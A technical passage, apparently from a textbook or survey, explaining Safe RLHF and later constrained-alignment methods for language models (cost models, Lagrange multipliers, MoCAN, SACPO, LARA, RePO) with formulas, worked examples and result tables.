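The reward model uses the ordinary loss for comparisons. For the cost model, let y₁ be the more harmful of two replies and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for a reply labelled safe. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂)).

The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so the other two terms are needed to make zero the boundary between safe and harmful replies. Suppose a harmful reply has a cost of 2 and a safe reply has a cost of −1. The loss is 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs would leave the first term at 0.05 but raise the loss to 4.07, because the safe reply would have a cost of 4.

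Dai and colleagues interpret the added terms as comparisons with an imaginary reply on the boundary, where the cost is zero. Labelling a reply harmful then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one. A cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that the reply is labelled harmful, and a cost of −3 to a 5% chance.

They also trained a cost model without the added terms, using first-round comparisons. It correctly predicted only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and harmful replies overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Adding the terms raised accuracy from 55.4% to 95.6% on the labels and from 69.5% to 74.5% on the comparisons.

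Later rounds were harder. The table shows the accuracy of each round's models and the share of safe replies in that round's data (calculated from the published counts of pairs).

| Round | Safe replies in the data | Cost model, safe or harmful | Cost model, which is more harmful | Reward model, which is more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 95.6% | 74.5% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 70% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 75.7% |
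| 3 | 89% | 85.9% | 74.2% | 77.3% |

If the third round's test data had the same mix, a model that labeled every reply safe would have been right 89% of the time, more often than the cost model. The label accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the cost model spotted the harmful replies that remained.

### From every reply to the average reply

Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every reply, then relaxed it to a limit on the average cost, J_C ≤ d. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. The paper uses the opposite sign for d, so its d = 3 means J_C ≤ −3. Reading it as J_C ≤ 3 would allow the average reply to be clearly harmful.

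A limit of −3 leaves a margin below the boundary, but nine replies at −5 and one at +15 would still meet it.

### One round of updates

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

1. The policy writes two replies to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them. Each score arrives at the last token of a reply, while a KL penalty applies at every token.
2. Two further networks estimate how much reward and how much cost to expect from each point in a reply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them the reward critic and the cost critic. With their help, the program computes a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for each token.
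3. PPO updates the policy using the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
4. The program updates λ from a moving average of recent costs.

Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. With λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is 1, so training makes the token more likely. With λ = 3, it is −0.25, so training makes the token less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the updates from growing with λ.

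To account for this division, Dai and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, each time with coefficient β. The combined score then contains β(1 + λ) times the penalty, and dividing by 1 + λ brings the coefficient back to β for any λ. The preprint uses β/2 in both places, which halves the effective penalty, although both versions of the paper list β = 0.1.

The published formulas apply PPO's clipping to the reward and the cost separately. Clipping takes the smaller of two values, which limits a term that training raises but not one that it lowers. As printed, the cost term therefore has no bound in the direction that reduces cost. OmniSafe, a code library from the same research group, avoids this problem by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping.

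The rule for the multiplier is

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (J_C − d),

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero, and the moving average smooths the noise between batches. The drawback is that a small multiplier recovers slowly. Suppose λ has fallen to 0.1, α is 0.04 (as in the second and third rounds), and the average cost jumps to 3 above the limit. λ then needs about 75 updates to reach 1, whereas the ordinary rule, which adds α times the excess, needs 8. The moving average adds a further delay.

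Each policy update also includes some supervised training on the instruction examples used to make the starting model, which helps the policy keep its general abilities.

### Three rounds, from Alpaca to Beaver

The starting model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts, so there were differences to compare. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model wrote three to six replies per prompt, annotators judged them, and new reward and cost models replaced the old ones. Data collection took about three weeks per round, and training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total.

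The prompts changed as the models improved. In the first round, 3,491 of 5,318 prompts were safety-related ones that the model did not yet handle well. By the third round, this had fallen to 942 of 5,550. To keep the data challenging, the researchers attacked the current model before the second and third rounds and added the successful prompts. Some attacks used role-play, some asked for the advantages of something harmful, and others dictated the form of the answer, such as a computer program. In other failures, the model refused but included harmful details in its refusal. Dai and colleagues see this as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless.

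Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Annotators and GPT-4 also compared the models' replies in pairs. The table shows Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B in Elo, a rating system from chess, and the win rate each gain implies on the usual Elo scale.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Implied win rate | Harmlessness | Implied win rate |
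|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

These gains come from the whole process, including new prompts and annotations, so they don't isolate the effect of the cost limit. In a narrower comparison using only the first round's replies, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall ranking, trained one reward model on it, and ran ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison changed both the annotation and the training objective, so either could explain the difference.

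### Fixed weights and a plain classifier

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with a fixed weight ν, a method they call reward shaping. They tried ν values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective while worsening the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still preferred Safe RLHF's replies.

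In theory, a fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier should do just as well, because the KL penalty leaves only one best policy at that weight. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from the path training takes, from gaps between the seven weights tested, or from chance. Dai and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The fixed score, as printed, also isn't divided by 1 + ν. With a weight of 100 and an unchanged β, the KL penalty would be about a hundred times weaker relative to the scores, which could explain some of the poor results at high weights.

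The practical argument for an adjustable multiplier is stronger. Nobody knows the correct weight in advance, and it changes whenever the reward or cost model is retrained. A developer can instead set a limit and let training adjust the weight. However, the multiplier has its own settings. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a high starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a low one to violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that automatic updates are standard but that empirical evidence about them is still limited.

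Dai and colleagues also replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier trained on the labels but not the comparisons, and harmlessness improved much less. Comparisons show which of two harmful replies is worse, which safe-or-harmful labels can't, so the policy can get credit for making a reply less harmful even if it is still harmful.

### How the multiplier moved

During the first round, λ fell once the average cost was within the limit, so training gave more weight to helpfulness. In the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, harmlessness stayed roughly level while helpfulness kept rising. A fixed weight would have kept rewarding safety beyond what the limit required.

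The multiplier λ measures how much reward the policy would gain if the limit were slightly looser, so a falling λ suggests that the policy gives up less reward to stay within the limit. If λ approaches zero, the policy can satisfy the limit with no noticeable loss of reward, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less at that point than they appeared to early in training. For example, a policy that has learned a useful and safe answer to a prompt gains little reward from a harmful one.

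This reading assumes that the policy was still responding to λ. In the first round, the policy's learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which shrinks the steps over time. Late in the run, λ could have kept falling because the cost was below the limit, with little effect on the policy.

### What the evaluation depends on

The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% is the strongest result because people made the judgements, though the cost model still had some influence on it. Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on data from all three rounds. They used these models, together with a small human evaluation, to choose which saved version of each policy to test in full. They also used the models to plot how the replies shifted towards lower cost and higher reward.

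This selection helped avoid overoptimised policies, and they applied it to all the methods they compared. But the cost models used in training and the unified cost model learned from the same kind of labels. If annotators consistently missed some kind of harm, training would not penalise it and the plots would not show it. The plots can show that training lowered the cost score, but not that real harm fell by the same amount.

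The human and GPT-4 evaluations shared some assumptions. GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness listed the 14 categories from the annotation guide. The instructions also told GPT-4 to expect more helpful information from replies that were already safe, so its harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness.

The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the attacks from each earlier round, but those attacks targeted Beaver-v1 and v2. Dai and colleagues report no new round of attacks on Beaver-v3, so the 2.45% rate does not measure how well it would resist attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. They also did not separately measure refusals of harmless questions, which were common when Liang and colleagues later applied Safe RLHF to a newer model. Finally, all the conversations had a single turn.

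### Safe RLHF-V: images and text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, extended the design to models that take images as well as text. The group built a dataset called BeaverTails-V, which has about 32,000 prompts with images and separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. They replaced the safe-or-harmful label with four levels (safe, minor, moderate and severe) because annotators noticed different parts of an image and often disagreed. On their seven-point safety scale, from −3 to 3, a bare refusal scores 0 and a refusal that explains the danger well scores 2 or 3, so the policy has an incentive to do more than refuse.

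The cost model's loss has the same form as before, with an adjustable weight on the classification terms. Learning to judge harm from images took more data than learning to judge helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model reached 82.2% accuracy and the cost model 54.5%, close to chance. The cost model reached 79.3% with 15,000 comparisons, and doubling that number added about one point.

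The main change in training is that the multiplier λ is kept between zero and a fixed maximum, because Ji and colleagues found that ordinary multiplier updates could make these models collapse. If the maximum is below the value needed to enforce the limit, training may never bring the cost within it.

GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of the starting models. The table gives win rates, where 50% means no change. The averages, calculated from the published results, cover BeaverTails-V and four other tests.

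| Starting model | Safety, BeaverTails-V | Helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | Safety, average | Helpfulness, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% | 77% | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69% | 72% | 71% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58% | 63% | 67% | 67% |

Both scores improved for all three models, but Safe RLHF-V did not produce the safest policies. One would expect this, because a safety limit only requires a policy to be safe enough, not as safe as possible. When Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with PPO on safety preferences alone, its safety win rate on BeaverTails-V was 96%. The evaluation again overlaps with the training data, because the instructions given to GPT-4o use the same seven-point scale that defined safety in the dataset.

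The comparison between fixed and automatically updated weights gave a clearer result than in the original work. On Qwen2-VL-7B, results with a fixed multiplier depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With automatic updates, both win rates ended at about 70% from every starting value tested. This seems to conflict with OmniSafe's warning about starting values, but the cap may explain the difference, since it keeps the multiplier from growing without limit.

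Ji and colleagues report that the starting model exceeded the limit, so the multiplier λ quickly rose to its cap and stayed there, which made this stage equivalent to training with a fixed weight. Then λ, reward and cost oscillated together while the cost stayed near the limit. Finally, reward and cost levelled off and λ fell to zero, which means the limit no longer constrained the reward. Refusals that include an explanation may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o is instructed to give them some credit for helpfulness too.

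### Other extensions

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up text dataset, adds severity levels and combines human and AI annotation to make the judgements more consistent. In robotics, *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a separate reward, cost and multiplier to train models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It does not use a fixed penalty because a high enough reward could outweigh the penalty for a risky movement.

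Other work enforces the limit differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors to Safe RLHF, including SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training, and HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

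Dai and colleagues built their unified models for evaluation, but *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them as the reward and cost for training Pythia-70m, a model about a hundred times smaller than Alpaca-7B. A policy trained on these scores can't be independently evaluated with them, so such experiments need a different judge for the final evaluation.

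## Solving for the multiplier before training the policy

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier λ while the policy is still changing. The two updates can keep reacting to each other without converging, and each new λ changes the objective a large network has to learn. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in principle, the KL penalty makes it unnecessary to adjust λ during training. A developer can compute the right λ from stored replies and then train the policy once.

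### Why alternating updates can circle

Suppose one update changes x to raise the product xy, while another changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, each round sets

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

Each round multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the point circles the solution about once every 63 rounds, and its distance doubles about every 140 rounds. If the second update uses the new x instead of the old one, the distance stops growing, but the point keeps circling. Its average over many rounds is then close to the solution, but that doesn't help much if the developer deploys the last policy.

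A policy and its multiplier can behave the same way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives an example with one prompt and two replies, with rewards of 1 and 0. The limit allows the first reply at most 30% of the time, and the reference model already gives it at exactly that rate. The best policy is therefore the reference model, and the correct λ is 1. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, standard updates never settled there. The KL penalty damps the circling, so updates with smaller steps can still settle, but more slowly.

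Another way to avoid circling is to train the policy almost to completion before each change of λ. Constrained DPO, which Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed in 2024, works this way. Trying ten values of λ then requires ten training runs, and after each run the policy must generate a large batch of new replies to measure the cost. Huang and colleagues add that Constrained DPO's update can make λ negative, which would reward harm.

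### A formula for the dual function

Take one prompt and a fixed λ. Training should maximise the average of r − λc minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). As with a single reward, the best policy reweights the reference model:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_x(λ),

where Z_x(λ) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over replies from the reference model, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take the logarithm of both sides, which gives

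r − λc = β log(π_λ / π_ref) + β log Z_x(λ).

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z_x(λ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the only best policy and its value is β log Z_x(λ). Averaging over prompts and restoring the limit gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β · (average of log Z_x(λ) over prompts) + λd.

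The trained policy doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer can draw replies from the reference model, score them once with the reward and cost models, and use the stored scores to evaluate D at any λ. The developer can reuse the same scores for other limits and values of β.

The slope of D is d − J_C(π_λ), the room left under the limit. The second derivative of D is the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex and the expected cost of π_λ never rises as λ increases. With one constraint, the developer can therefore find the correct λ by binary search, raising λ when the cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. If the cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, then 0 is the correct value. The developer can compute the cost at each step without generating new replies, by averaging the stored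 costs with weights proportional to exp((r − λc)/β).

### The three replies again

Replies A, B and C have costs of 0, 2 and 10 and rewards of 0, 6 and 10. Let the reference model give them equal probability, and set β = 2 and d = 3. Their weights are then 1, exp(3 − λ) and exp(5 − 5λ). Setting the expected cost to 3 and rearranging gives

7 · exp(5 − 5λ) = 3 + exp(3 − λ).

Both sides are about 11.1 at λ = 0.908. The weights are then 1, 8.10 and 1.58, which add up to 10.68. The expected cost is (2 × 8.10 + 10 × 1.58) / 10.68 = 3.00, and the expected reward is (6 × 8.10 + 10 × 1.58) / 10.68 = 6.03.

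| λ | A | B | C | Expected cost | Expected reward | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% | 8.99 | 9.47 | 8.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 5.76 | 7.68 | 5.77 |
| 0.75 | 7.2% | 67.9% | 25.0% | 3.85 | 6.57 | 5.33 |
| 0.908 | 9.4% | 75.8% | 14.8% | 3.00 | 6.03 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 2.64 | 5.79 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.2% | 1.48 | 4.40 | 6.43 |

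D is lowest where the expected cost equals the limit. The KL penalty removes the tie between B and C at λ = 0.5, and probability moves gradually from C to B as λ rises. The penalty lowers the expected reward from 6.5 to 6.03, partly because it keeps some probability on the refusal.

A weaker penalty makes the expected cost more sensitive to errors in λ. With β = 2, setting λ too low by 0.01 raises the expected cost by about 0.04. With β = 0.1, the same error raises it by about 0.9, from 3 to about 3.9.

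### MoCAN: one search and one training run

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B from which Safe RLHF started. Their method, MoCAN, has three steps:

1. The reference model writes 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models score them.
2. Gradient descent on D finds λ.
3. The policy learns from pairs of replies labelled according to r − λc.

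The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. For the best policy, a reply's score equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt, so the constant cancels when two replies are compared. DPO therefore replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy to predict the preferences.

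In this step, MoCAN draws the winner of each pair in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K (about 27,000 training pairs) at random instead of using the human preferences. Each reply wins with probability σ(d), where d is its r − λc minus the other reply's. In the three-reply example, B would beat C 96% of the time at λ = 0.908.

Huang and colleagues chose eight target reductions in expected cost relative to the reference model, where a negative reduction is an increase. They computed λ for each target and trained eight policies with β = 0.1.

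| λ | Predicted reduction in cost | Achieved reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, and in the other two cases the policy was safer than predicted. This is good evidence that the calculation carries over to a trained network. But the predictions and the measurements both come from the same cost model, so the table can't show whether real harm fell by these amounts. The intervals come from resampling the evaluation scores and don't include variation between training runs.

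GPT-4-turbo also compared the policies with the reference model. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was safer than both Safe RLHF's first-round model and DPO policies trained only for helpfulness or only for safety.

Each policy took about 15 hours to train on a single GPU using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Huang and colleagues estimate a saving of at least 25% over iterative methods. This estimate is rough because their main comparison is with constrained training by Moskovitz and colleagues, which took 20 hours per run but used the much smaller GPT-2.

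### PECAN: no reward or cost model

PECAN, a second method from the same paper, needs only human comparisons. It first trains one DPO policy for helpfulness and another for safety. It then uses each policy's β log(π/π_ref) in place of the corresponding reward or safety score, both to search for λ and to label pairs for training the final policy.

Scores learned only from comparisons have no fixed zero, and the unknown offset can differ between prompts. So a developer can't impose an absolute limit such as J_C ≤ −3 on these scores, but can require a minimum improvement over the reference model, because the offsets cancel when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's. Huang and colleagues state the constraint this way for both methods. If the cost model has a fixed zero, an absolute limit d is equivalent to a required improvement of J_C(π_ref) − d.

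PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4-turbo comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two preliminary policies, whose log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the reward and cost models did. Because PECAN doesn't use a cost model, they could not compare its predicted and achieved safety as they did for MoCAN.

### What the reference model has to supply

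The search can only reweight replies that the reference model has already written. Huang and colleagues found that λ settled with about 600 prompts, but that fewer than about 100 replies per prompt made it too large, especially under strict limits. Suppose the reference model gives a good safe answer 1% of the time. A set of 128 stored replies will include no such answer 28% of the time, and a set of 20 will include none 82% of the time. The limit then looks harder to meet than it is, so the search raises λ. If the reference model almost never writes a useful safe answer, a larger λ only shifts probability towards refusals. Safe RLHF is less affected because it keeps sampling from the policy as it improves.

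Errors in the learned models also matter more as the policy moves away from the reference. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the cost difference between two replies from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that the true improvement in safety falls short of the required one by at most

(ε/√2) · (1 + √M),

where M is the average of (π/π_ref)² over replies from the reference model. For the policy in the three-reply example, the bound is about 1.7ε. For a policy that gives only replies from a set to which the reference model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 23ε. The cost model can be accurate on ordinary replies and still say little about such a policy.

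The trained network is another source of error, because the closed-form solution is exact only for a policy that can take any form. MoCAN doesn't adjust λ during training, so it can't correct for a network that fails to match that solution. The results above suggest that this error was small for one 7-billion-parameter model and one constraint.

### Aligning in two steps

The formula for π_λ also splits into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this split in a method called SACPO. It first trains the policy for reward with a KL weight of β, then trains the result for safety with the reward-trained policy as the new reference model and β/λ as the new KL weight. The steps can run in either order, and each can use a different training method to suit its data.

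In the three-reply example, the first step gives the policy in the λ = 0 row of the table, with C at 87.6%. The second step has a KL weight of 2/0.908 = 2.2, so it multiplies B's probability by exp(−2/2.2) = 0.40 and C's by exp(−10/2.2) = 0.011. After rescaling, the probabilities of A, B and C are again 9.4%, 75.8% and 14.8%. With real networks, any error in the first step carries over into the second.

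SACPO does not find λ. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out that its error bound depends on the gap between the λ used and the correct one, which can be arbitrarily large. Their own method first trains a policy π_r for reward with DPO. It then trains the final policy on pairs in which annotators judged one reply more harmful, with the loss

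−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(safer)/π_r(safer)) − log(π(more harmful)/π_r(more harmful))]).

The published version of this loss also contains π_ref, but it cancels, leaving the same loss as SACPO's second step with DPO. Du and colleagues add an outer loop that updates λ and retrains the final policy each time. Their method trains two kinds of model, while Safe RLHF and constrained DPO need three (a reward model, a cost model and a policy). This saves memory but requires the repeated retraining that MoCAN avoids.

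Du and colleagues report that their method did better than SACPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They report that it did about as well as P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO without theoretical guarantees. It clearly outperformed SafeDPO, which trains only one model. SafeDPO swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs ordinary DPO.

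### Making the last policy converge

Developers who keep the alternating updates can instead damp the circling. In February 2026, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proposed "optimistic" updates, which predict the next policy and multiplier and use the predictions to correct the actual step. For the multiplier, the practical version replaces the latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the cost was 3 above the limit in the last round and is 2 above it now, the update uses an excess of 1. Over a run, these updates add up to the running total of excesses plus the current excess. These two parts are the integral and proportional terms of the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues used for robots, applied here to log λ.

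The paper proves that the final policy and multiplier, and not just their averages, converge to the solution, with the error bound shrinking by a constant factor each round. For a neural network, they converge to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends partly on the smallest probability the policy gives to any reply. With about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, this probability can't exceed 10⁻⁹⁴, so the theorem doesn't give a usable error bound for a language model, though it does explain why the updates are stable.

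In a test on Alpaca-7B, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and finished with a higher reward and better safety scores than standard updates. The step sizes, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the networks and 0.5 for the multiplier, were deliberately large enough to make the standard updates unstable. The result shows that optimistic updates work better than standard ones when the settings are bad, but they may add little when the settings are good.

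Liu and colleagues also prove convergence for an alternating method that uses no reward or cost model. In each round, people compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and judge whether single interactions are acceptable. The algorithm converts the vote shares into score differences. The error shrinks at a polynomial rate in the number of updates, the length of the interactions and the number of human judgements. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, so the guarantee doesn't suit large language models. The method is also impractical for them because every policy update requires new human judgements.

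### LARA: applying the multiplier while the model writes

Once λ is known, a developer may not need to train the policy. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, computes λ from the same dual function and uses r − λc to choose among replies from the unchanged model. In its simplest form, the model writes 20 replies to each prompt and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc. Changing the limit requires only a new search for λ, but generating each answer takes 20 times as much computation.

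LARA searched for λ using 20 replies that the reference model wrote to each of 2,000 prompts. It repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes in total, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results as a safety margin. The table shows a range of limits for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Limit d | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
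| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The policy met every limit that had a solution, usually with about 0.13 to spare. The cautious choice of λ probably explains some of this margin. The small number of replies per prompt may also contribute, since Huang and colleagues found that small samples make λ too large. The formula predicts the cost only approximately, because picking the top-scoring reply also differs from sampling from π_λ. Near −4.5, λ rises steeply because almost none of the model's own replies are safer.

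The limit was −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because Llama already had a much lower cost before training. The cost model learned only from comparisons, so these limits have no absolute meaning.

The paper also bounds the error in λ, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. Even for the three-reply example, with λ searched between 0 and 2, the bound would need more than 10⁵⁰ sampled replies to become useful, so confidence in the method has to come from experiments.

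On 1,024 test prompts, LARA scored as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless under Safe RLHF's unified reward and cost models, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between the two. λ can also steer each token during generation, but computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation. All three token-level methods tested gave less helpful replies than the starting model, according to the unified models' scores. CD-Q was the strongest, probably because it predicts the final score of an unfinished reply, whereas ARGS, for example, scores unfinished replies with a reward model trained on complete ones.

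GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated best-of-20 replies similarly whether they were chosen with λ = 0, the calibrated λ of 0.6 or λ = 2. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them. But the same result would appear if a larger λ mostly selected replies that the cost models happen to favour, and only human ratings could tell the two explanations apart.

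## Limits on the average, on each prompt, and with stated confidence

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe replies to some prompts can offset harmful replies to others. For example, costs of −5, −5 and +9 on three prompts average −0.33, which meets a limit of zero even though the third reply is clearly harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

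The multiplier λ does not prevent this, because it weights every unit of cost equally. Lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −8 improves the objective as much as lowering the harmful reply's cost from 9 to 6. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ falls, which weakens the pressure to make the harmful reply safer.

Peng and colleagues showed that a model can have an average cost below zero and still give many unsafe replies. They used prompts on which Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's starting model, already had an average cost below zero, yet nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Late in Safe RLHF training, about a third of the 128 replies in each batch were still unsafe.

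### Counting only the harmful replies

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims for a cost of at most zero on every reply to every prompt. Let C⁺ be the larger of C and 0. Since C⁺ is never negative, its average can be zero only if no reply has a positive cost. RePO therefore maximises

J_R − λ · (average of C⁺) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the example, the values of C⁺ are 0, 0 and 9, with an average of 3. Making the two safe replies even safer doesn't change that average. After each batch, the penalty weight follows the rule

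λ ← min(λ + α · (average of C⁺), λ_max).

With α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.3 in the example, while the ordinary rule would lower it by 0.03. Under RePO's rule λ never falls, so it is a growing penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier. The zero-duality-gap theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a policy whose average C⁺ is strictly below zero, and C⁺ is never negative. The cap λ_max is necessary because a language model gives every possible reply some probability, so the true average of C⁺ never reaches zero and λ would otherwise keep growing.

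RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe replies for the policy update. Safe replies contribute only their reward advantage A_R, and unsafe replies contribute (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF. RePO sorts whole replies by their cost because the cost advantage A_C is measured relative to the policy's usual cost. A token in a harmful reply can therefore have a negative cost advantage if the policy usually does worse.

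A limit on every reply can reduce the achievable reward. In the earlier three-reply example, with an average limit of 3, the best policy gave the risky reply C one time in eight and had an average reward of 6.5. If the limit applies to every reply, the best policy always gives B, for a reward of 6, but the exact penalty weight no longer matters much. Subtracting λ for each unit above the limit gives C a score of 10 − 7λ, which is lower than B's score of 6 for any λ above 0.57.

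Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. In the table of results, the first three columns of figures come from the same reward and cost models, and the last comes from GPT-4o on a different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe replies (cost model) | Safe replies (GPT-4o) |
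|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought the average cost on Llama to almost 7 below the limit, yet the cost model scored nearly a quarter of the replies as harmful, because safer replies offset them in the average. RePO produced more safe replies on both models without reducing helpfulness, at least as measured by the reward model it trained on. SACPO gained more reward on Llama but left the average cost well above zero.

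Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the C⁺ term alone, but other settings also differed. In the Llama runs, RePO multiplied the reward part of its objective by 0.05 and left the cost part unscaled. The listed settings for Safe RLHF include no such scaling, and its policy learning rate was less than half of RePO's. Some of RePO's advantage may therefore come from the heavier weight on cost.

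A limit of zero on each reply is also less strict than it sounds, because a reply with a cost of zero still has a 50% chance of being labeled harmful. RePO does not push the policy to lower a reply's cost from −0.1 to −3. The average costs in the table are still far below zero, probably because what the policy learns from unsafe replies also lowers the cost of its other replies.

### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

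Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only violations, but they define a violation differently. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

J_R − λ · max(J_C − d, 0)

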